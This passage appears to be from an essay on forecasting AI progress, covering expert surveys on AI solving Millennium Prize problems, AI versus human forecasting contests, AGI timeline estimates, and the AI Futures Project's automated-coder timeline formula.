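In August and September 2025, the Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

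Many of the forecasters who gave low estimates argued from what models could not do. One wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics at all and could only apply known techniques. Several pointed out that models solved less than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Others thought that language models would never be creative enough and that AI needed an entirely new design. This reasoning is close to the second step of the argument against sudden jumps, which is that a failure shows the models lack an essential ability.

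But forecasters who gave low probabilities had other reasons too. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another within five years is about 18%, almost the same as the median expert's 20% for AI by 2030. They also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. If the Institute waits for the award before it counts a solution, their forecasts may prove correct even if AI solves a problem by 2030.

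Forecasters who gave high estimates relied on recent successes, such as the olympiad medals, and on the fact that computers can check proofs. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians would solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. OpenAI announced its own solution 20 months after that statement.

If that solution is correct and counts, the likelihood rule gives people who forecast 50% for 2030 five times as much credit for this event as people who forecast 10%. One event cannot prove that arguing from failures is a bad method, and the Institute's summary doesn't measure how much each reason lowered anyone's forecast.

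*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) recounts its author's 2025 view that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He suspected that they might be unsuited to forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. His description was probably accurate at the time, but it was a poor basis for predicting the next year's progress. In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled people on its forecasting benchmark.

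A separate contest supports this. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* mentions two predictions of when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two, which already looks much closer to correct.

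### Missed jumps or steady trends?

Most of the recent errors came from underestimating a steady trend. Forecasters who extended the line that the Epoch Capabilities Index has followed since September 2024 would have done better than most experts. The results looked sudden partly because scores on individual benchmarks rise fastest in the middle of their range, and partly because people had expected slower progress.

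Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, were a real surprise of another kind. They suddenly raised FrontierMath scores, though the immediate gain on the general index was small. The mathematics results of 2026 are harder to classify, because FrontierMath scores may have been rising steadily in log-odds, but hardly anyone had a measure that connected those scores to famous open problems.

This record is strong evidence against the third step of the argument, that AI gains missing abilities slowly. It is much weaker evidence that a large jump in general ability is likely, because someone who underestimates a steady trend for 18 months will be surprised repeatedly even if no jump happens.

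### What forecasters expect now

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

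The panel also gave percentages for a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, but these are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Institute asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description. An answer of 25% could come from someone who sees a one in four chance that progress will be so rapid that everybody agrees, or from someone who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

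The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its researchers forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from the uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it is now U, doubles every d months after subtracting one, and must reach A, then

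months to wait = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, or until about May 2028 counting from August 2026. He also forecasts by assuming that events continue to follow *AI 2027* at a slower pace. The automated coder would then arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

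He takes some confidence from the agreement between several methods, but they are not fully independent. The same person chose the inputs, and the group admits that its existing views may have unconsciously influenced those choices. The result also depends on poorly measured numbers. If the uplift today is 1.2, near the top of the range in one METR study, the same formula gives a wait of 33 months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a shorter wait, with an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but they rely on people's own impressions.

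Kokotajlo's colleagues are more cautious. Eli Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. He gives an 80% chance by January 2035.

All of these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a deliberate slowdown made them wrong, that would not mean the forecasters had misjudged the technology. The group now also includes the time needed to train new models, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely in its calculations.
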